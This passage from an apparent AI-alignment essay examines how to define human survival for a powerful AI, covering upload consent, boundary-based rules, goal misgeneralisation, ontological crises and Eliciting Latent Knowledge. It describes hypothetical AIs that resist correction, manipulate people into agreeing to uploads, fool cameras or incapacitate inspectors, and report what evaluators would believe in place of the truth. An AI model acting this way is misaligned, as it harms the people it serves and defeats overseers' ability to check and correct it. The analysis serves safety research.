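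"Without it" needs a definition too. An AI that ran all the farms could stop feeding people and claim that they were no worse off than without it, since they would also starve if it vanished. The comparison should be with a world in which people had never come to depend on the AI. Even with that definition, the AI could upload people by force and claim that none of them had died.

A clause that gives no credit for copies would rule out forced uploads that destroy the brain, because it would count the end of a biological life as a death, whatever copies exist. Philosophers dispute whether a person survives uploading, but a designer can tell an AI not to assume so without settling the dispute. The clause would also forbid destructive uploads that people want, and it wouldn't stop the AI from secretly scanning people without harming them and running the copies.

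The final step requires a person's consent before any upload, destructive or not, and exempts destructive uploads from the rule against killing if the person agreed. This excludes secret copies and restores people's freedom to upload. It also means an AI can again try to replace living people through destructive uploads, which the previous step had prohibited, by getting them to agree.

In plain words, the whole clause is:

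*At every moment from now on, at least N people are alive in working bodies. Each was alive at the start or had a living parent who already counted. The AI never makes anyone more likely to die than they would have been without it. No copy counts as a person or makes up for a death. The AI uploads nobody who hasn't agreed beforehand, freely and with a full understanding of what will happen.*

To write this as a condition over time, let t₀ be the starting moment. Let C(t) be the set of people alive in working bodies at time t who either were alive at t₀ or had a parent in C when they were born. Let r(x, t) be person x's risk of biological death at time t because of everything the AI does, leaving out uploads that x agreed to, and let r₀(x, t) be the risk without the AI. The clause then requires that, for all t ≥ t₀,

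the number of people in C(t) ≥ N,
r(x, t) ≤ r₀(x, t) for every x in C(t), and
if the AI uploads x at t, x agreed before t.

Each column of the table adds one requirement to those on its left. "Yes" means that the outcome meets every requirement up to and including that column, with N set at 5,000.

| Outcome | Alive on a final date | Every moment | Minimum number | Descent | No killing | No credit for copies | Consent |
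|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only files, emulations or frozen embryos | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Humans regrown after a gap | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| One person at a time | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lab-grown replacements, with no gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 5,000 survivors, everyone else killed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
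| 5,000 survivors, everyone else uploaded by force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if uploading counts as survival | No | No |
| 5,000 survivors, everyone else steered into agreeing to upload | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if uploading counts as survival | No | Yes, unless "freely" excludes it |
| Descendants altered a little in each generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while they still count as human |

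Continuity alone doesn't secure a good or free life either, so 8 billion people under permanent guard would pass every column.

### What strict wording would forbid

Without the consent step, an AI would have to refuse to upload a dying woman who wanted it, even if the scan would take only a few days from her biological life. With the step, it would still have to refuse once the population was down to the minimum, whatever the remaining people wanted. Greenblatt's definition of extinction avoids this conflict by excluding cases where humans who could have continued make an informed decision to end their species or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. A designer who agreed with him would waive the minimum when people chose freely, and would then depend entirely on being able to tell when a decision was free.

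The clause would allow brain preservation for the dying if it began after death. But delay damages the brain, so the best time to begin may be just before the heart stops, which the clause would treat as killing. Its exemption covers only uploads, so the designer would have to extend it to preservation.

Any rule based on live birth could fail to protect babies who develop in artificial wombs. Suppose a baby leaves her mother at 23 weeks and finishes developing in a bag of fluid. She might count as born when she leaves her mother, or only when she leaves the bag. If a machine carried her from the beginning, a rule that requires birth from a mother would never count her as human, and an AI that protected only those who counted would have no reason not to kill her.

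The clause built above has a similar fault, because it protects only people in C(t). Someone grown from a genome bank without human parents would be outside that set, though they could suffer and die like anyone else. The solution is to use two definitions. A narrow one can determine who counts towards N, so that the AI can't use substitutes to reach it, while a much wider one determines whom the AI may not kill. The wider one could include emulations that might be conscious, without counting them towards N.

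### Banning copies or giving them no credit

A designer who distrusts substitutes might go further and forbid the AI to make or keep copies. If the ban applied to everyone, fertility clinics would have to empty their freezers, and people could not store embryos as insurance against an asteroid, preserve brains, or choose to upload themselves. Not counting copies toward the survival goal would leave all of these legal.

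Credit matters because it affects how much danger to living people an AI will accept. Let d be the chance that every living human dies, and a the chance that an archive would then bring people back. An AI that treats restoration as success puts its chance of failure at

d × (1 − a).

If stored copies count as survival, the AI fails only if living people die out (probability d) and the archive also fails (probability 1 − a). When a is 99%, the AI would accept a hundred times as much danger to living people for the same chance of failure as it would if copies didn't count. If copies don't count, its chance of failure is d, however good the archive is. This removes the moral hazard that IUCN warns about with extinct species, and people can still keep the archive as a backup.

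A ban on copying people might still help against an AI that wanted to sell the copies to aliens, since it would have nothing to sell. But an AI willing to break the rule against killing would probably break the ban on copying too, so the ban would mostly restrict people and well-behaved AIs.

Giving copies no credit has a serious drawback. If an asteroid killed everyone, the clause would have failed permanently, because nothing that happened later could undo the break in human survival. The AI would then have no reason to open the archive, or even to keep the freezers running. The designer could add a second instruction to restore humanity if no living humans remain. It should rank strictly below the first, so that no chance of a successful restoration could justify any extra risk to the living. The second instruction would also depend on the AI being right that nobody was left.

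### When agreement to an upload counts

The clause requires consent beforehand, whereas Greenblatt's exemption also covers people who never agreed to the upload but would be fine with it on reflection. In a rule for an AI, that exemption would let the AI act on its own prediction of what people would eventually think. Asking the emulation afterwards wouldn't be much of a check, because the AI built it and could have altered its opinions.

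Greenblatt also suggested that an AI with some respect for people might naturally follow a rule against uploading anyone who considers uploading death "unless there are no better options". An AI that runs the world could still upload these people under that exception, because it decides which options there are.

Consent given in advance has the same problem. An AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a shelter and a far more comfortable upload. The critic who raised this case thought that fully informed people mostly wouldn't call the upload death, but that people with their present beliefs would consider it closer to death than to survival, and wondered whether a public poll could help settle the point. Greenblatt replied that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths made little difference to his numbers.

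It could make a large difference to the clause. Suppose a woman values her present life at 100, an upload at 40, and a place in a crowded shelter at 30. If the AI offers her an upload in place of her present life, she refuses. If it moves her into the shelter first, she accepts, although the upload is no better than before. Her consent should therefore count only if, in her own judgement,

the value of the upload > the value of the life she would have had without the AI's interference.

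By this test her acceptance in the shelter doesn't count, since 40 is less than 100.

The test does not help if the AI leaves her present life alone and offers an upload that she values at 1,000. It is hard to argue that an honest, generous offer wrongs her. But if nearly everyone accepted, few living humans would remain. Nobody could promise her that the emulation would feel anything, and if it didn't, the offer would be worth nothing to her, however pleasant the simulated world looked from outside.

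Repeated offers could also wear people down, because a destructive upload is final and a refusal lasts only until the next offer. If 2% of the remaining people accepted each year, then after 50 years the share who had accepted would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%,

and after a century it would be 87%, although 98% of those asked had refused every time. Long waiting periods would help, as would a rule that only the person may raise the subject. A scan that left the brain intact would help more, since she could talk to her emulation before deciding whether to give up her body.

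Young children and people with severe dementia can't give informed consent. Parents already consent to surgery for their children, but surgery is meant to keep the child alive, and it's disputed whether uploading would do that. If parents couldn't consent to uploading for their children, some would have to choose between uploading themselves and staying with their children.

### Protecting boundaries instead of defining survival

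David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad, would rather tell an AI what it may not do to those who already exist. In a 2023 comment, he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite aim for the first very powerful AI, because it is much less ambitious than asking the AI to serve human values. Lakin collects his statements on the idea in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of something that works).

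The mathematics comes from Andrew Critch, who also co-wrote the *ARCHES* paper. Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines an organism's boundary as roughly a Markov blanket, a layer that separates the inside of a system from the outside. A person's skin and senses give the general idea, because the world normally affects her insides only through them. Someone who knew the present state of her insides and her boundary could therefore predict what would happen inside her next, and would learn almost nothing more from the state of the world beyond. Writing V for the inside, B for the boundary and E for the environment, this is roughly

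I(Vₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Bₜ) ≈ 0,

where I measures how much knowing E improves the prediction of V. A bullet breaks this pattern, because it lets the outside world act directly on the inside of the body.

Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a fairly small set of understandable prohibitions would be enough to make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. *Safety first* explains that designers following this plan would specify the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. The AI would protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

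This approach avoids much of the difficulty with substitutes. A destructive brain scan crosses a person's boundary whatever philosophers decide about uploading, and storing the result doesn't undo that. The AI also wouldn't need to know which biological account of species is correct.

The scoring can also make copies useless to the AI. In 2022 Dalrymple described a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that provides basic security and nothing else. Its score depends on whichever citizen fares worst:

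score = the minimum, over all citizens i, of −harm(i),

where harm covers both violations of a citizen's boundary and any shortfall in basic access to natural resources. A billion happy emulations can raise a sum, but they can't raise a minimum. Eric Neyman reached a similar idea independently in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025).

However, the minimum score across citizens depends on who is on the list. If people leave the list when they die, an AI could kill everyone and have no harmed citizens left to lower its score. If the dead stay on the list, the first murder might put the score as low as it can go, so further murders would not lower it further. Adding up all the harm would fix that, but it would let the AI violate one person's boundary to protect another's.

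Consent is a problem for this approach too. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an exchange between Dalrymple and Lakin, Dalrymple describes a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgery. Critch hopes to develop "boundary protocols" that would let people agree to such exceptions. Dalrymple thought these would be better than his own version if they worked, but he couldn't see how to work out the mathematics. Any protocol that allowed the surgery would also have to deal with cases where an AI had arranged for people to want uploading.

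An AI could also end humanity without violating any boundaries. A critic in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* imagines one that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. A defender of boundaries suggests that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would take something from them and so violate their boundaries, but this only helps if the AI made a promise. Dalrymple's requirement of basic access to resources might cover the case, provided it includes working farms and power stations as well as land and water.

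The same critic asks whether killing Hitler in 1940 would have been wrong. The defender considers telling the AI to minimise the total number of violations, but dislikes how close this is to utilitarianism. This rule would also permit the substitutes again, because the AI could keep the total very low by putting everyone into cryogenic sleep.

Brain scans weaken the idea in a more basic way. Lakin points out that a person is sovereign to an observer only to the extent that the observer doesn't know what is going on inside them. He thinks the abstraction "falls apart" if an AI has a detailed scan of someone and can run it. Dalrymple suggests that the AI could still use boundaries to identify the humans in the world and treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if its model could predict their every move, though he says he hasn't thought much about this.

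Some critics also doubt that a Markov blanket can follow a person around. If the blanket is a fixed set of places, a person leaves it by walking away. Others think a more flexible definition could solve this, and Critch's version is approximate anyway. Harder questions include when a foetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol someone may serve a guest before violating the guest's boundary.

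A rule about boundaries doesn't ensure that the species survives either. If people stopped having children, humanity would die out within about 120 years, even if no one broke the rule. Someone who cares mainly about individuals might accept that, so long as the AI had done nothing to cause it. But anyone who wants the species to continue would have to add a separate goal, and that goal would need a survival criterion.

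Dalrymple agrees that he mainly means the boundaries of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and perhaps those of nations and institutions. But a bacterium also has a boundary in Critch's sense, and a running emulation might too, so someone still has to tell the AI which boundaries belong to beings that matter, and how much those beings matter. This is probably easier than defining humanity, because the designer can start with the people who are already alive, and almost nobody disputes that they count. The disputes would be about newcomers, such as an emulation that asks the AI not to delete it.

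## How an AI would tell living humans from substitutes

A rule about living humans restrains an AI only if the AI's idea of a living human matches ours. Developers train a modern AI on examples instead of writing its concepts by hand, so it can learn a concept that fits every example but differs from the one they intended.

### What the examples leave open

Almost everyone people have ever counted as alive had a living human body, a working human mind and a human mother who gave birth to them. These features have nearly always occurred together, so past cases give little guidance on which of them matters.

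| Example | Living human body | Working human mind | Human mother gave birth | Do past cases settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, alive |
| A corpse | No | No | Yes | Yes, not alive |
| A stone | No | No | No | Yes, not alive |
| A brain-dead patient on a ventilator | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Someone grown from a genome bank in an artificial womb | Yes | Yes | No | No |
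| Someone whose body and brain machines have replaced bit by bit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A simulated mind copied from nobody | No | Yes, if software can have one | No | No |
| A body grown in an artificial womb without a working brain | Yes | No | No | No |

A rule can answer yes or no for each of the last five rows, so 2⁵ = 32 different rules agree with all the settled cases. Most are too strange for anyone to propose, but "has a living human body", "has a working human mind" and "has all three features" are all reasonable. An emulation built from Anna's brain scan doesn't clearly belong in any one row, because whether a mother gave birth to it depends on whether it is Anna.

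Language models can draw on more than past cases, because their training data includes a great deal of writing about uploading. But novelists and philosophers disagree about whether an emulation is alive. A model can learn which of them would call it alive, and its own behaviour could still follow any of several rules.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, using simple games. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. When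 keys became plentiful, the agents routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests. An AI that protected genomes as a means of keeping people healthy might similarly come to value the genomes themselves.

One of their mazes closely resembles the problem of emulations. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made that choice wrong, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

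A few examples that separate the features can help a lot. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, CoinRun agents became much better at pursuing it. In a maze, though, agents that had learned to find cheese in one corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Developers could train an AI on stories about emulations and regrown humans, with labels for which ones count. That would cover only the substitutes somebody had thought of, and the developers would have to agree on the labels.

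More recent work suggests that the feature an agent picks is partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result in the earlier maze, so the favoured feature evidently depends on the details of the set-up.

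The order of training also mattered. Goals from the first stage persisted through the second, and if both stages shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. If this result carries over, an AI that first learned to protect whatever talks like a person, and later trained on people who talk and also have bodies, might give bodies little weight. That is a long extrapolation from toy mazes, but language models also go through several stages of training and can generalise strangely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on a narrow subject, even unpopular aesthetic tastes, can make a model broadly misaligned.

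*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a different way of choosing the training situations. An agent's regret in a situation is

the best reward available − the reward the agent gets.

Training that concentrates on the situations with the most regret gives more weight to rare cases in which the right goal and a wrong one lead to different actions. In simple grid worlds, this worked better than training on a random mix, though not in every case. To use it here, someone would still have to construct the cases that involve emulations and supply the correct reward for each.

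Greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem by itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an AI plans towards the wrong goal, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because it helps the AI pursue that goal more competently.

### When the AI's picture of the world changes

Even if an AI's concept of a living human matched ours at first, it might stop making sense as the AI learned more about the world. De Blanc (2011) gives the standard account of this problem, which he calls an ontological crisis, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of things and states that an AI's model of the world contains. De Blanc imagines an AI whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the AI replaces classical physics with a quantum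 model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

His proposed solution is to translate. Let U be the goal, defined on the states of the old model, and let φ be a map from each state of the new model to the old states it most resembles. The AI can then judge a new state s by

U(φ(s)).

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both maps until each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible.

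He tested this on an AI that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The method matches the new ends to the old ones, so the goal carries over perfectly. The new middle square has no clear counterpart, and φ assigns it about half to the old second square and half to the old third.

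The example works well because the AI's sensors could pick out the goal's location. If the goal had been to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would score 1 and the middle one about 0.5. An emulation might be like that middle square. An AI that mapped it half to "living person" and half to "recording" would give it half credit. If the AI maximised total credit, it would then produce emulations in place of people, because emulations take fewer resources.

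In a more detailed model, "person" could translate to a body, which biology describes as a self-sustaining organism, to a pattern of information processing in any material, or to a lineage of parents and children. All three translations pick out the same 8.2 billion people today, so a method that only checks predictions about today's world could find them equally good. De Blanc calls his own method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model.

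In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 paper from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching an AI's model of the world to a human one. They consider an AI that models the world in terms of low-level physics and has to say how many people are in a room. A correct translation exists, but it may be very complicated. They also imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without representing what individuals believe or want. Such an AI might forecast humanity's future accurately and have nothing in its model that corresponds to Anna. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither simpler nor more detailed than ours and people have no words for them.

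### What ants would have to ask of humans

A designer can at least discuss emulations, because people have already imagined them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers options that people can't imagine. He supposes that ants could have decided what humans should do for them.

In one of his stories, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, usually in time to save the ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

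In another story, the Ant Hill is a "sacred concept" that humans may not alter. Humans guard the hills from disease and meteorites, plan to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun ages, and fill the galaxy with laboratories for this purpose. But the ants never leave Earth, even if they would like to, because moving them into space would violate the concept.

A clause that requires living human bodies works much like the Ant Hill rule. It could exclude even substitutes nobody has thought of, since they wouldn't be living human bodies. It would also rule out changes that people might welcome. And it depends on the protected concept referring to something definite. Conitzer mentions that people may care about what happens to ghosts, which puts an AI that knows ghosts don't exist in a difficult position. An AI that agreed with Parfit about personal identity might have a similar problem if told to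 keep "the same people" alive.

Conitzer raises several of the analogy's limits himself. It applies only to an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and he acknowledges that many researchers have a less capable system in mind. Unlike ants, people can also learn and can ask an AI to explain an unfamiliar option. So the analogy has little bearing on genome banks and brain scans, which people understand well enough to reject, and more on whatever an AI might invent after someone has ruled those out.

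### What is true and what the cameras show

A designer could avoid the translation problem by defining the goal through the AI's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. The AI might have to ensure that it keeps receiving video of healthy people, reports from doctors and messages of approval. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about what happens in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the AI may learn to manipulate.

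Simulated people could supply all three signals. A behavioural simulation can write a doctor's report or appear in a video, and the creatures at the end of *AI 2027* exist only to give approval. Christiano and colleagues list other ways the pictures could be misleading. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture or automata. The people might be real but trained to act happy, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons.

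More cameras and human inspectors would help against a weak AI. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a strong AI incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report itself.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes questioning the AI about what is really happening. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan, then choosing a plan whose video people like. To predict the video correctly after someone tampers with the camera, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. Developers could add a reporter, a part of the system that answers such questions, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

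Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates what the AI knows into human terms. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If every living human had died but the video showed a cheerful crowd, the first would report the deaths and the second would say that everyone was fine. If the people labelling the training cases sometimes made mistakes, the second would score better, because it would copy the mistakes.

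Christiano and colleagues tried to find a training method that always favours the honest reporter. For example, developers could penalise complexity, because the dishonest reporter needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the AI's model differs enough from ours, honest translation may be even more complex. Every method they examined could fail in this kind of way, though in 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

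Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a limit on such methods in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the evaluator's judgments are always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training depends only on how the AI behaves, and does not favor any AI over others that behave equally well, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgment rather than reporting what it believes. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI the training produces will be dishonest in this way.

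The theorem shows what may happen but not how likely it is, and it does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internals. It also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer if nothing in the AI's model corresponded to the subject of the question.

Methods for examining a model's internal activity have made progress. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple probes recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's internal activity. Researchers test such tools on models trained to use a secret word internally without revealing it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles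 can recover information that appears nowhere in the text the model was given.

The same paper is about blind spots that oracles can develop for particular concepts after fine-tuning. Such a blind spot would be a serious fault if the concept were "alive". *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A secret word is also an easy test in one respect, because the researchers know the word and can check the answer.

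There is also some evidence that asking a model what it believes works better with stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred a model's beliefs from many of its responses, then checked how much they could learn from one direct question about probability. For the best models, the answer gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full inference, while weaker models' answers were much less informative.

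In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how reliable its evaluator was, then told it after training that its evaluator was better than any it had met. The hope, applied here, is that an AI would answer as if its evaluator could see what the cameras miss. They trained a small model to check one-digit additions, with a reward that partly favoured agreeing with the user. It accepted an average of 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% after ordinary training, but three of the nine runs failed to improve.

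Christiano and colleagues make the task easier by asking only for answers that would be clear to someone who knew the facts. In their view, if it is ever ambiguous whether humans are alive and healthy, "something has already gone wrong". An AI that treated every doubtful case as a failure wouldn't need a theory of uploading, but it would also reject a future in which people had happily chosen to become emulations.

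They also suggest asking why things look as they do. A chair normally looks the same as it did yesterday because nothing has happened to it, but if someone has swapped it for an identical one, it looks the same because they chose a matching replacement. An AI could be asked the same question about Anna. If she looks and talks as she did yesterday because she went to bed and got up again, she hasn't been replaced. If it is because the AI built something to resemble her, the answer reveals the substitution, whether or not the substitute is conscious. For a newborn, the questions can continue back through the parents to people who were alive before the AI did anything unusual. This resembles the descent rule in a continuity clause, with the advantage that it doesn't require a complete definition of a human.

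### When the judges are replaced too

An AI that replaces people with substitutes also replaces the people who would judge whether it had met its goal. Emulations would be poor judges in their place, because the AI could have edited them.

Christiano and colleagues propose separating the people who judge a possible future from the people who live in it. To score a plan, the AI would predict how people in one possible future would judge another if they could ask today's AI what it expected to happen there. The AI would then gain nothing by making a future's inhabitants easy to please, because other people would be judging that future. But the judges would depend entirely on getting honest answers, since they couldn't visit the other future to check.

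### Deferring to living people

The main alternative to a fixed definition is an AI that tries to do what living people mean, asks them when it is unsure, and lets them correct it. Its great advantage is that it can handle substitutes nobody foresaw. If a designer forgot to exclude some new kind of storage, an AI following the fixed definition could store people that way, whereas an AI that deferred to people would describe the idea to them and learn that they didn't want it.

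Christiano and colleagues sketch one approach, in which each person uses the AI's honest answers to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now and picks the one they would most trust to decide what comes next. That version then picks another, and so on. A version who had died or missed a meal would be a poor choice, so the AI has a reason to keep people safe. Questions about uploading could wait for later versions, who might understand them better, while the AI keeps options open.

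Small errors could add up over such a long chain. If each day's choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreparably wrong, the chance of getting through 50 years would be

0.9999^18,250 ≈ 16%.

Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because their choices today shape who they will be tomorrow. They also worry about influence too subtle to notice, such as an advertisement that leads someone, years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. They tentatively suggest comparing that person with the many other versions of them who might have seen different advertisements. If almost all of those versions would dislike the result, the AI should discount it. This comparison might also reveal that an AI had quietly talked people into uploading.

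An AI can't defer to people as fully when they can't understand the choice. In Conitzer's last story, a Council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand relativity, and decides to send some ants off at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, since ants that understood relativity would be very different from real ants. An AI in the Council's position would act mostly on its own view of what was good for us.

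Deference also requires the AI to know whom to ask. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, note that an AI told to do what humanity means still needs the right notion of "humanity". Suppose it counted emulations. It could run 10 billion agreeable ones alongside the 8.2 billion living people, and

10 ÷ (10 + 8.2) ≈ 55%

of those it consulted would approve of whatever it proposed.

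The AI would still have to identify living humans, but this would be easier because it could start with the people alive when it is switched on, whom almost every concept of a living human includes. Those people could then decide whether to include anyone else, such as a child from an artificial womb or an emulation that asks for a vote. Mistakes about borderline cases would matter less, because the people already included could correct them.

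That works only if the AI accepts correction. Yudkowsky and Soares think this matters much more than pointing the AI at exactly the right notion of humanity, and they expect it to be difficult. An AI that is good at steering towards a goal will tend to steer around attempts to change it. They describe a willingness to allow such changes as a kind of "injury to its steering abilities", and they think this willingness would be hard to preserve as the AI became more capable.
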